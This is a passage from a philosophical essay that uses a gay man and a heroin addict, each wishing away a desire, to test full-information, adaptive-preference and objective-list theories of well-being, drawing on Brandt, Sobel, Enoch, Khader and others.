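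Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed much the same operation in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI that kept his goals but corrected his belief would give him water, whereas one that only predicted his choice would hand him the bleach. Because the proposal covers everybody, the AI would correct the wishes of the gay man's neighbours in the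 same way, and their condemnation would count only if it survived the correction.

### Correcting the two men's beliefs

Suppose each man explains why he wants to be rid of his desire, and an adviser who knows the facts goes through his reasons one at a time.

| | Belief behind the wish | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man | Attraction to men is an illness | Falls, because the attraction does not in itself impair anyone's health |
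| Gay man | Men who love men never find lasting happiness | Falls, because many do |
| Gay man | Prayer or treatment could remove the attraction | Mostly falls, because there is no good evidence that either works |
| Gay man | His parents will reject him | May well be true |
| Gay man | God forbids sex between men | Depends on whether God exists and what God commands |
| Addict | Heroin may kill him | True |
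| Addict | He is neglecting his daughter | True, if he is like many addicts |
| Addict | Craving heroin proves that he is worthless | Falls |

Without the first two beliefs, the gay man has much less reason to wish his attraction away, and without the third he has less reason to spend years trying. The addict loses only his contempt for himself, since his fear of dying is well founded. Louisa Degenhardt and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality among Regular or Dependent Users of Heroin and Other Opioids*, pooled 58 studies and found that about 2 in 100 users died each year, nearly 15 times the rate for people of the same age and sex. Learning that some people do quit may even strengthen his wish to stop, if he has been telling himself that nobody manages it.

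This difference between the men is real, and the adviser can find it without asking what anyone approves of. But it depends on facts that could have been different. In 1985, an honest adviser would have had to tell the gay man about AIDS, which no drug could then control. That would have given him a strong reason to avoid some kinds of sex, but not to stop loving men. A safe supply of heroin would weaken the adviser's case for quitting, just as it weakens the case based on Heathwood's long-run total.

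The belief about the parents raises a different difficulty because it is true, and society has made it true. An adviser cannot ignore the prospect that the man will lose his family, his job or his life. In a country that executes gay men, the adviser might wish that the attraction would disappear. But he would know that people have seldom managed to remove such an attraction, and would more sensibly tell the man to be discreet or to leave the country. He might give the same advice to a member of a forbidden religion. That advice would no longer apply once the danger had passed, unlike the advice to stop using street heroin.

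The belief that God forbids sex between men is the hardest to handle. If no God forbids it, a fully informed adviser would know this and would not fear hell. If God does forbid it, the adviser would know that too and would presumably tell the man to resist. A theorist who doesn't know which is true can only say what the advice would be in each case. Brandt required only the information available at the time, but believers and unbelievers also disagree about what the available evidence shows. If the theorist leaves theology out, the adviser can't address the reason that matters most to a devout man.

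Some people condemn homosexuality without relying on any fact. A man may think that sex between men is simply wrong, whatever its effects and whether or not God exists. Brandt's reflection is supposed to be value-free, so nothing in it contradicts this view. A theorist could add the premise that harmless love is not wrong, but the adviser would then be repeating the theorist's own moral view.

### When the aversion outlasts the belief

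The gay man's wish may also have a source he does not know about. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would feel differently if she realized that her passion came from a desire to impress people. Full information includes self-knowledge, so the adviser would know this about her. If Byrnes is right about where second-order desires come from, both men would discover something similar about their wishes to change. This discovery could weaken both wishes, and the addict would then have to rely on his other reasons.

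The gay man who no longer accepts the norm but still flinches when a colleague asks about his weekend may already know everything in the table. Brandt would have him bring the facts to mind repeatedly until the shame faded, but psychologists would have to test whether it would fade.

One trial gives little support to the hope that shame disappears soon after the beliefs behind it. In *LGB-Affirmative Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Young Adult Gay and Bisexual Men* (2015), John Pachankis and colleagues offered 63 men therapy to help them cope with stigma, some immediately and others after a wait. The therapy reduced depression and drinking problems, but measures of stress from stigma, which include shame about being gay, improved only slightly. The trial is only a rough test of Brandt's idea. It was small, a few months of therapy is far less than the unlimited exposure he had in mind, and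 the therapists took the men's side, which he would not have allowed.

The two versions of the procedure treat lasting shame differently. If the man's shame would survive every exposure to the facts, Brandt must call it rational and count it alongside the attraction. Railton's adviser need not share the shame, but he has to treat it as a fact about the man. If it would spoil any relationship for the rest of the man's life, the adviser may recommend against looking for a partner. If it would fade after an awkward year, the adviser will tell him to look for one despite the shame. The verdict therefore depends on how this particular man would react over time, which even a complete list of facts about homosexuality would not reveal.

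### Too many lives for one adviser

Several critics have argued that nobody could know enough to serve as the adviser. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable because the adviser is supposed to know what every possible life would be like from the inside, and some experiences depend on not having had others. In Sobel's example, someone who has lived through many first kisses cannot experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

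*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by a writer called gwern, describes the two kinds of adviser that Sobel offers as a choice. A "serial" adviser experiences the lives one after another, so the earlier ones affect how he sees the later ones. An "amnesiac" adviser avoids this by forgetting each life before starting the next, but his judgments at different times may conflict, and something still has to combine them. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to near-perfection would think the ordinary person better off dead. Yudkowsky replied that this worry depends on the human habit of feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser who judged the lives themselves, rather than how far they fell short of his own, would not have that reaction.

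Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, raised a related objection. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains it by comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing between ice creams, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, choosing between these lives means developing some sensibilities and stifling others, and only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both might be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

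These arguments make a complete ranking of lives doubtful, but a theorist can often do without one. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compared Alice, who lives for one day and spends it reading a good book, with Bob, who lives for one day and spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Alice's day is obviously better. The reply was that some computer programs will obviously stop, although no general method can decide this for every program. That is a fair point about ranking all lives, but the typical addict's case needs only a few comparisons between lives that differ greatly. Another commenter suggested that two lives may simply be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other.

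For the devout gay man, though, Rosati's objection casts doubt on whether the adviser could reach a verdict at all. The man's choice may lie between a celibate life at the centre of his church and a life outside it with a man he loves. The adviser may need to feel what prayer and obedience mean to a believer to appreciate the first life fully, and to have stopped seeing the relationship as a sin to appreciate the second. It is far from obvious that one person could do both and still prefer one life to the other.

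Similarly, an adviser who knew a heroin addict's craving vividly enough to feel it might recommend the drug. Yudkowsky imagines a version of himself who is addicted and thinks heroin is "an absolutely great idea". He does not want the fact that he would feel this way to count as a reason to give him heroin. He proposes that a person's present values should judge possible future experiences, including future desires, without taking on the strength of those desires.

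Someone who has never tried heroin can predict that he would come to love it and treat that prediction as a warning, which protects him. But the gay man who hates his attraction can reason the same way about happiness with a man. A theorist who wants to count the man's future contentment but not the addict's future enthusiasm needs a reason for the difference. To find one, the theorist could use Mill's test and ask people who have lived both ways whether they would go back, leaving out anyone who is in the middle of a craving or afraid of their neighbours. Their answers would be evidence about the typical case, but weaker evidence about the devout man, because those who left his church may have been the least devout to begin with.

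### Advice that a person can use

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what he cares about, and he may not care about what his adviser wants. In Norlin's example, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. An addict who has stopped caring about his daughter may also be unmoved by an adviser who still loves her.

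Norlin replies that the objection applies only to *full* information. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Most versions of the paired cases need only these modest conditions, not knowledge of everything about every possible life. The addict needs to be sober and out of withdrawal, and the gay man needs to know some happy gay couples and not be terrified.

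A devout man may object that the adviser has left out his ideals, since he wants to be a certain kind of person and not just to satisfy his existing desires. Rosati thinks full-information theories cannot deal properly with this objection because they identify a person with his current motives. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among his motives, so the adviser already takes them into account. This reply meets the objection, but it also means that the man's religious ideal influences the adviser's advice in this case.

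Shemmer (2011) adds, in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, that an adviser cannot want someone to want what it would be irrational for him to want, and that what is rational for him depends on how he could come to want it. If the adviser knows there is no hell but cannot convince a believer of this, it may be unreasonable to want the believer to act as if there were none. Shemmer thinks that only one interpretation of Railton's view is coherent and that this interpretation avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections. The drawback is that the advice for two equally unhappy gay men may differ because one of them is easier to persuade.

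Velleman's objection is more troublesome for the paired cases, because it applies even when the facts are few and everyone accepts them. He argued that people can represent the same fact in words, pictures or imagined sensations, and that these can move them differently. Brandt's instruction to face the facts vividly does not specify which to use. An addict who pictures his withdrawal may want to stop, while one who pictures the first minute after a dose may want to carry on, and neither has a fact wrong. Gibbard made a similar complaint in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. If he vividly imagined his fellow diners' digestion, he might not want to eat with them, but that would not make dinner parties irrational. An equally anatomical description of sex between men could put the gay man off, just as one of sex between a man and a woman might put off a heterosexual.

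A theorist could require the person to consider the facts presented in many different ways, and look for a preference that stays the same throughout. The addict's wish to live may well stay the same. But the theorist has to decide how long the person should spend on each presentation, and that decision may affect the result.

### Why correct desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles these theorists to correct anyone's desires. People check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and checking the batteries would be pointless. Similarly, if desires make things good for a person, it is hard to see why mistaken desires would not do so too. If desires only help him detect what is good for him, it makes sense to correct them, but then something other than his desires makes it good.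 The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) similarly asks whether something is in my interest because my ideal self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is in my interest.

Enoch suspects that theorists idealize desires because actual desires give embarrassing answers. The paired cases raise this suspicion because someone who already believes that the addict should stop and the gay man should not try to change may choose whichever correction gives that result. The procedure would then restate the belief without supporting it.

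Sobel (2009) replies that the correction has a purpose of its own, which is to make a desire more truly a desire for its object. He argues that a desire resting on a false picture is really for the option as the person imagines it, rather than as it is. He compares the correction to finding out which ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester has the person clean their palate between flavours and try them in different orders. The tester needs no view about which flavour the person ought to like, and only wants them to know what each is like.

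This fits the gay man well. When he wishes his attraction gone, he may be wishing for a life he imagines, in which he is a cheerful husband free of shame. The option he actually has may be a lonely marriage and many more years of trying. Sobel's argument helps less with the addict's case, because the addict knows exactly what heroin is like and craves it as it is. On this ground, his craving deserves as much authority as any other informed desire. If anything outweighs the craving, it is the strength of his other informed desires.

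Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig the results would choose an adviser whose opinions are so hard to discover. This answer works well for theories of well-being in general but is weaker here, since most people feel sure what the adviser would tell these two men before they have thought about his psychology. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already conceded that his argument does not apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel counts both Brandt and Railton among them. For the paired cases, the dispute bears less on what the adviser says than on whether it is true because he says it.

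### A coherent Caligula

Each correction so far has changed a desire by changing what a person believes or imagines. The philosopher Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes someone who has nothing to correct. Her ideally coherent Caligula, based on the Roman emperor, values torturing people above everything else. He knows all the facts, including how his victims feel, and none of his other values conflict with this one. Unlike the ordinary sadist, he has no friends he would be sorry to lose and no suppressed sympathy that an adviser could awaken.

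Street holds that what a person has reason to do depends on his own values and what follows from them, so she accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture. She argues that this seems outrageous partly because people imagine a normal man who happens to enjoy torture, when anyone who really fitted the description would be more like an alien. Everyone else would still have excellent reasons to stop him. Critics find it incredible that his victims' pain gives him no reason to stop. Giving Caligula more information would not settle the dispute, because he is already fully informed.

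No real emperor was like him, but the paired cases include less extreme versions. A gay man may value purity above love, expect no reward for it, know that he could be happy with a partner, and still want his attraction gone. An addict may know the risks, have no children to neglect, and prefer ten years with heroin to forty without it. If both men would keep these attitudes after learning every fact, however it was presented, Brandt has to call them rational, and Railton's adviser will probably tell the first to keep resisting his attraction and the second to keep using heroin. Someone who thinks both men are still making a mistake has to consider more than what they would want if fully informed, perhaps including how they came to want it.

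## Judging a desire by how it was formed

A gay man who knows all the facts may still value purity above love because the adults around him shamed every boy who looked at other boys. A theorist who finds no mistake in the man's current beliefs may object instead to how he came to value purity this way.

This kind of objection matters most when a person has absorbed a norm so fully that they no longer feel any conflict. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man whose deeply religious community abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer romantic relationships with women because relationships with men are closed to him. Suppose he is also content in his marriage and glad of the preference. He may still feel some attraction to men, but he no longer wants to act on it. A theorist who looks only at what he chooses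 and endorses will find no reason to question his preference.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and Elster held that people can relieve the feeling, without noticing, by thinking less of the thing they want. He used the idea against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Once the fox has stopped wanting the grapes, these utilitarians have to say that he loses nothing if someone fences them off.

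Elster contrasted sour grapes with character planning, in which a person deliberately changes his desires to suit his circumstances. Both can leave people content, but Elster expected that sour grapes tends to make them exaggerate the faults of what they cannot have, while character planning tends to make them look for merits in what they can have. A gay man who enters a monastery might teach himself to love its music and friendships, and still admit that life with a man would have been good too. If the thought of two men together begins to disgust him instead, sour grapes is the more likely explanation.

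Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that people often call a preference adaptive without saying which options it compares. In his example, a teenager would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. She has always preferred philosophy to law, so none of her preferences has adapted. A preference would have adapted only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. What it takes to get an option also matters. If the fox can reach the grapes only by risking his neck, he can sensibly leave them alone while admitting that they are sweet.

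Pettigrew applies the same distinction to the gay man. If he prefers a woman and his community to a man and exile, he has weighed two bundles and chosen the better one. His preference is adaptive only if he would choose the woman even when he could keep his community either way. Many men who marry under pressure have probably not adapted in this sense, because they know what they are giving up.

Neither of the felt desires in the paired cases is sour grapes. The gay man's attraction persisted although its object was out of reach, and the addict's craving grew because he kept getting heroin. But the gay man's wish to be rid of his attraction may be sour grapes, since he may have turned against loving men because he could not have it. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving can't be explained this way, because he still buys heroin every day. He cannot reach sobriety, so sour grapes would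 lead him to decide that sober people lead dull lives, as some addicts do.

This difference is real, but it does not show which wish deserves respect. An addict who loses his supply in prison may persuade himself that he never much liked heroin, and his family will be delighted. Enoch thinks such a change is often somewhat irrational, because it is made for the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the pain of wanting the grapes is a reason to stop wanting them, but it doesn't make them less sweet. Enoch adds that adapting can still be a very good idea, and may be a way for people living under oppression to survive.

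### Contentment with very little

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue against theories that measure well-being by desire or satisfaction. Sen observed that people who live with long-term deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were an especially deprived group. A government that relied on such reports to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

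In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand water and electricity. A theorist who equates well-being with satisfied desire may have to say that the programme made them worse off at first, because it gave them desires that were still unmet.

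These examples show that contentment is poor evidence that someone has enough. They don't all show that preferences have changed, because people can get used to a condition and still wish it were different. Enoch cites research on patients with permanent colostomy bags, who are happier than they had expected but would still prefer to live without the bag. The widows may likewise have complained less about illness without wanting health any less.

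Sen's argument applies to a gay man who has learned to expect nothing from life except to be left alone, and at least as well to an addict with a steady supply who wants only the next dose. Most people would say that the addict is doing badly, however satisfied he is. But Sen and Nussbaum can reach that conclusion only with a standard of a good life that does not come from the deprived person's own wants. Nussbaum accepts that some adjustment of desires is healthy. For example, people do not spend their lives mourning that they cannot fly.

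### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader supplied a standard in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about development work. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions. It is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person probably would not have formed it in better ones. The four attitudes of the two men would typically come out like this:

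| | Inconsistent with basic flourishing? | Formed in bad conditions? | Likely in good conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay man's attraction to men | No | Yes, but they did not cause it | Yes |
| Gay man's aversion to loving men | Yes, if it cuts him off from intimacy | Yes | No |
| Addict's craving for heroin | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Addict's wish to stop | No | Partly | Yes, if he were addicted |

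Only the gay man's aversion clearly meets all three conditions. Khader can therefore discount the wish that conflicts with his attraction without discounting the addict's wish, even though the addict's parents and teachers helped to form it. Her test handles these two wishes better than Elster's mechanism does because it considers a wish's effects on the person as well as its origin.

Whether an addict's craving meets Khader's three conditions depends partly on how it began. The craving of a man who started using heroin because he was homeless and in despair may meet all three. The craving of a prosperous surgeon who became addicted after stealing painkillers from work does not, because it formed in excellent circumstances. Khader can still hold that the surgeon's craving is as inconsistent with basic flourishing as the homeless man's, since her term doesn't cover every preference that is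 bad for someone.

The test depends heavily on what counts as flourishing. If intimate love is part of it, the gay man's aversion is a serious obstacle. If friendship and useful work are enough, a celibate life may be consistent with flourishing, and some people in tolerant societies do choose one. A monk passes the test if he would have taken his vows whatever his society thought of homosexuality, but he might not if he took them to escape his attraction.

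### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch looks for the fault in how a preference was formed. His main example, taken from work by Khader and others, is a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. If she wholeheartedly endorses this preference, it is fully her own by an account like Frankfurt's, which is based on whether a person's desires conflict with her higher-order desires. Enoch thinks her lack of inner protest is a sign of how deep the oppression goes.

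Enoch also rejects the suggestion that her preference is suspect because of what she prefers. A woman in an equal society might go hungry for her husband out of love, without anyone expecting it of her, and that choice could be her own. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would not be fully that person's own. Enoch therefore proposes that a preference lacks autonomy to the extent that injustice towards the person shaped it. By autonomy he means, roughly, being the author of one's own life and living by one's own deep commitments. A preference is less autonomous when the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in producing it.

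An injustice in a preference's history does not by itself discredit the preference. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and locked for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. He learns to love playing and still loves it after his release. He would not have taken up the piano without the kidnapping, but the wrong done to him seems incidental to his love of it. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly how this case differs from the hungry woman's, except that her preference responds to what is unjust about her circumstances.

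His proposal clearly counts against the gay man's aversion if threats, beatings and humiliation produced it, but not against his attraction, which they failed to remove. It also applies to Pettigrew's contented husband, who endorses his preference and feels no conflict.

The addict's wish to stop usually passes this test. Teaching a child that heroin is dangerous doesn't wrong him, so that influence doesn't count against the wish. But police may also have beaten him, and doctors may have refused to treat him, in which case injustice helped form the wish too. Enoch finds it plausible that a preference with two causes, each sufficient on its own, can still be autonomous. An addict who would want to stop anyway because of his overdoses and his daughter has such a preference. The gay man's aversion might be another if a sincere religious belief would have produced it without any cruelty.

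Injustice shaped an addict's craving if a drug company lied to him about how addictive its pills were, but not if he tried heroin at a party out of curiosity. It would be strange if this difference decided whether the craving should guide him, since the two cravings may feel the same and do the same damage. Enoch can avoid this result because he presents injustice as just one source of lost autonomy. He allows that a preference may also lack autonomy because it conflicts with the person's higher-order desires, which would cover most addicts who want to quit. But this would also cover a gay man who hates his attraction, unless the theorist first discounts the hatred because of its history.

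Enoch also thinks that a person can make such a preference his own. Perhaps he has to learn how injustice shaped it and then endorse it for motives that injustice did not shape. A gay man who left his church, lived happily with a partner and later returned to celibacy might qualify.

### Acting as if one believed

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, which asked whether consent can make a conditioned desire authentic, also proposes a psychological test of a desire's history that does not mention injustice. Desires usually arise when a belief combines with an earlier desire. Someone who wants a milkshake and believes that a glass contains one will want the glass. If he learns that it contains used motor oil, he stops wanting it. But the paper also describes desires that do not respond to beliefs in this way. Its author once cut himself with a knife while opening a box. A week later he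 reached for a knife to open another box and snatched his hand back, although he still believed that he could use it safely.

The paper attributes the urge to a "quasi-belief", a mental state that affects desire as a belief would, although the person doesn't hold the belief and can't find it by introspection. A desire is alien if it comes from a quasi-belief. This fits the gay man who has rejected his church's teaching but still recoils when another man takes his hand. He acts as if something terrible were about to happen, though he doesn't believe it. It may also fit an addict of twenty years who knows that the next dose will disappoint him but is drawn to it as if it would be wonderful. His wish to stop is based on beliefs he does hold, so it is authentic even if he learned those beliefs from his parents.

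The test is much less useful for the gay man who sincerely believes that God forbids his attraction. His aversion follows from that belief, so it counts as authentic, however brutally his community taught it to him. A new user's desire for heroin also counts as authentic if he correctly expects the drug to be delightful. The test detects desires that don't follow from a person's beliefs, whereas Enoch is most concerned with people whose beliefs and desires have adapted together.

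### Two difficulties for Enoch

Pettigrew objects that injustice can shape a preference that seems entirely a person's own. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always liked to solve his problems alone. The man realizes that he can't end police intimidation and street attacks by himself, and grudgingly joins an activist group. He comes to love working with the others, and eventually he would choose to defeat homophobia with them even if he could do it alone. His preference is adaptive, and oppression led him to it, but it would be odd to tell him that it isn't really his.

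Enoch might answer that the activist has made the preference his own, or that injustice matters no more here than in the piano example. The second answer is hard to accept, because the activist's preference is a direct response to injustice. The first is better, but people who have adapted to oppression in worrying ways may also have reflected on their lives. It may be more important that the activist's preference is a way of resisting the wrong done to him, while the hungry woman's helps continue the wrong done to her. A purely historical test misses this difference because it leaves out what preferences do.

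Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. On that account, whether a want has adapted in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. But whether a society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether its members get what they want, not counting wants that have adapted in the bad way. Pettigrew imagines a society that trains women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-centred, then gives each group the roles that suit it. Everyone is satisfied and nobody's preferences are extreme. He thinks that, on Enoch's account, there may be no fact about whether this society is unjust.

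The circularity matters little in the gay man's case as long as his society enforces its norm with violence and dismissal from work, because those are wrongs whether or not he has adapted to them. It is a more serious problem if his parents were kind, nobody threatened him, and every story he heard as a child ended with a man marrying a woman. A critic would have to show that such an upbringing wronged him, and his parents would deny it. Enoch accepts that his test needs a theory of injustice. The verdict on a stigmatized fetish would also depend on that theory.

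### Adopting a ready-made value

People can also lose touch with what they care about even when nobody has oppressed them. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one way this happens. Value capture occurs when someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about their step count. Applicants to law school may likewise stop asking what kind of education they want and choose the highest-ranked school that admits them.

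Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) compares such measures with the scores in games. A player can care intensely about points for an evening and then stop, and he can choose a different game if he doesn't like what this one rewards. It is much harder to stop caring about a ranking that decides who gets hired. Institutions use numbers because people far away can compare them without knowing the details of anyone's life, which also means the numbers cannot reflect those details.

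Nguyen's complaint is that the law student no longer fits a value to his own life or changes it when it fits badly. This differs from Elster's complaint because the student has not given up something out of reach. It differs from Enoch's because nobody has to have wronged the student, who may have welcomed the ranking.

Value capture could affect either man's wish to change. Suppose the addict joins a recovery programme that counts days without heroin. He wanted to be a reliable father, but he begins to care mainly about the count, and after one lapse on day 200 he feels he has lost everything. The gay man's church might have him report how many days he has gone without looking at another man. Nguyen's objection applies to the count, and doesn't settle whether either man was right to want to change. An addict in a bad month may be better off with a crude number, because heroin has crowded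 out whatever richer values the number would replace.

### What a bad history proves

All these tests face the objection that every desire has causes outside the person, and most have social ones, so influence alone cannot discredit a desire. Elster, Khader and Enoch respond by picking out particular kinds of influence, but each must still explain why that kind matters.

Dale Dorsey argued in *Adaptation, Autonomy, and Authority* (2013) that adaptation is not what makes these preferences bad. Comparing people with the same preference but different histories gives his view some support. Two women might go hungry for their families, one because she adapted to her society's norms and the other because she took up the practice from an eccentric book. If both become ill and neither benefits, adaptation seems unlikely to explain why the practice is bad for the first. Likewise, a gay man's loneliness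 is no easier to bear if his aversion has an innocent origin. History may still matter in other ways, such as in determining who owes him an apology.

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argued that satisfying an adaptive preference can be better for someone now than the alternative, because some experiences change what a person cares about so thoroughly that different things become good for him. For example, a man who at twenty gave up the idea of loving men may, at sixty, have a wife he is fond of, four children and a congregation that depends on him. Leaving them for a man might do him little good now. Terlazzo can accept this and still hold that the preference was bad for him in another respect, because his younger self would have had a better life without it.

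This is a humane way to think about the older man, since it neither insults his life nor excuses the people who narrowed it. But the same reasoning could apply to heroin addiction. If decades of use have changed an addict so much that nothing else appeals to him, heroin may now be the best thing for him, even though he would have been far better off never trying it. That may be true of a few very ill people on prescribed heroin. Most addicts can recover more than this, though, and Terlazzo's argument doesn't support continued use if other things could still become good for them.

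Some theorists think adaptive preferences prove that well-being depends on corrected desires rather than actual ones. Lemaire (2020), however, argues in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* that we should not erase or replace adapted attitudes by asking what a person would want if she were autonomous, or in any other ideal condition. He also argues that a theory of actual attitudes can explain why a person's well-being should not be limited to getting what she has adapted to want. The hungry woman illustrates how this might work. She prefers to give her food away, but she also hates feeling faint and would love to have the energy to play with her children. She already has all these attitudes, and most of them count in favour of her eating.

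The same reasoning helps with the case of a gay man who is lonely, misses an old friend more than he admits and dreads coming home, because a theorist can count these feelings without declaring his aversion inauthentic. It doesn't help if he has adapted so completely that he no longer has these feelings. Lemaire also has to count the addict's craving, and can reject it only if the addict's other attitudes outweigh it.

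Enoch partly agrees with these critics. If desires are like itches, he writes, where they came from doesn't affect whether scratching helps. If they are responses to reasons, their history may matter, but then a theorist has little motive to base well-being on desires. He claims only that the hungry woman's choice lacks the value a choice has when it is part of shaping one's own life, though eating less might still satisfy her.

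### Who may interfere

Another worry is that officials will use these tests to overrule people. Enoch distinguishes two senses of autonomy. One is living by one's own commitments, which unjust influence undermines. The other is having the last word, as the hungry woman does whenever she decides what to eat. He thinks that if injustice shaped her preference, the usual reason to leave her alone, respect for a life she is shaping herself, weakens or disappears. He calls this conclusion dangerous and adds that it does not in itself give anyone a reason to interfere. Interference often fails, outsiders can easily misread how a preference was formed, and forcing her would still take away her last word.

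He especially wants to protect people who have made the best of bad options. A gay man who marries because the alternative is prison has chosen sensibly, and a reformer who prevented the marriage without removing the threat would leave him worse off. But agreeing to marry rather than go to prison does not mean the man has agreed to live in a society that offers him only those two choices.

The case is different if the same man asks a therapist to remove an attraction that his upbringing taught him to loathe. On Enoch's view, consent shaped by injustice may not justify treatment as consent usually would, so the therapist needs some other justification, which is hard to find because the evidence that such treatment works is poor. An addict who asks for help to stop using heroin rarely raises this problem, because he has good reasons to stop that do not depend on any injustice.

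Khader answers the charge of paternalism partly by defining adaptive preferences by their effect on flourishing. She thinks that describing deprived people as lacking autonomy encourages others to ignore what they say. She also starts by assuming that people generally want to flourish. If someone seems to want something harmful, outsiders should first ask whether they have misunderstood that person's culture, or whether the person is choosing the best option their circumstances allow. Often the right response is to change those circumstances. In every case, Khader wants the people concerned to help decide what would improve their lives.

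This would make a social worker slower to assume that a married gay man has deceived himself. She would ask what he values in his marriage and what he thinks would happen if he left. A pastor could talk just as respectfully with a contented gay couple while believing that a permissive culture had wronged them by hiding the truth about sex. Both would claim to be helping people flourish. Khader hopes that people from different cultures can agree on a minimal idea of flourishing, and they may well agree that it includes food, health and friendship. The pastor could accept all of that and still deny that love between men is part of flourishing.

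## Goods that depend on neither desire nor approval

The pastor and the gay couple disagree about what flourishing includes, and neither side can settle the matter by reporting what it wants or what its neighbours admire. Many philosophers think that some things make a person's life better or worse regardless of what that person wants or what others admire. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit named such views objective-list theories. His examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities, awareness of true beauty and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include deception, loss of liberty and sadistic pleasure. Other theorists add intimacy, health and achievement to the goods.

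A theorist with such a list can distinguish the paired cases by what each desire leads to. Heroin endangers the addict's health, takes attention he would otherwise give to work or learning, and damages his relationship with his daughter. A partner gives the gay man intimacy, and the only goods he loses by it are those his neighbours take away. The theorist will therefore advise the addict to resist his craving, and to get rid of it if a treatment works, but will advise the gay man to follow his attraction where he safely can. This advice stays the same even though both men wish their desires gone. It also doesn't depend on how the desires began, although the result of Khader's test depends on that as well as on flourishing.

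The same list gives believable answers about coffee drinkers, mountaineers and lovers, who each share something with the addict. Coffee drinkers give up almost nothing. Mountaineers risk their health but gain achievement and often friendship. Someone newly in love neglects his hobbies for intimacy. The typical addict gives up most of the goods on the list and gets only relief or pleasure in return. The theorist can also say that the sadist's enjoyment makes his own life worse, which Heathwood could not.

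Explaining why a thing belongs on the list is harder. A patient who gets pure heroin from a clinic, keeps his job and sees his daughter every weekend loses few of the goods named so far. A theorist who still thinks the patient lives badly can add self-command to the list, but may seem to have done so only to get the verdict he wanted. The gay man's neighbours could likewise use Parfit's example of parenthood to conclude that he lives badly, at least where the law forbids gay men to adopt.

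### Kant and Aristotle on inclination

Immanuel Kant judged an action by its maxim, the principle the person acts on, rather than by its results. A maxim has roughly the form "in circumstances like these, I will do this for that purpose". In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks whether the person could will that everyone act on the same maxim. In one of his examples, a man in need borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man could not get money by making one, so his maxim fails the test. An addict who makes the same false promise to his sister on his way to a dealer also fails it, however strong his craving.

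Kant thinks our duties don't depend on what we feel inclined to do. He imagines a man who has always enjoyed helping others, until his own grief leaves him unable to feel for anyone. If the man still helps out of duty, Kant thinks his action has moral worth for the first time. By this standard, the LessWrong commenter who helps sick friends without enthusiasm does better than someone who helps only because he enjoys it.

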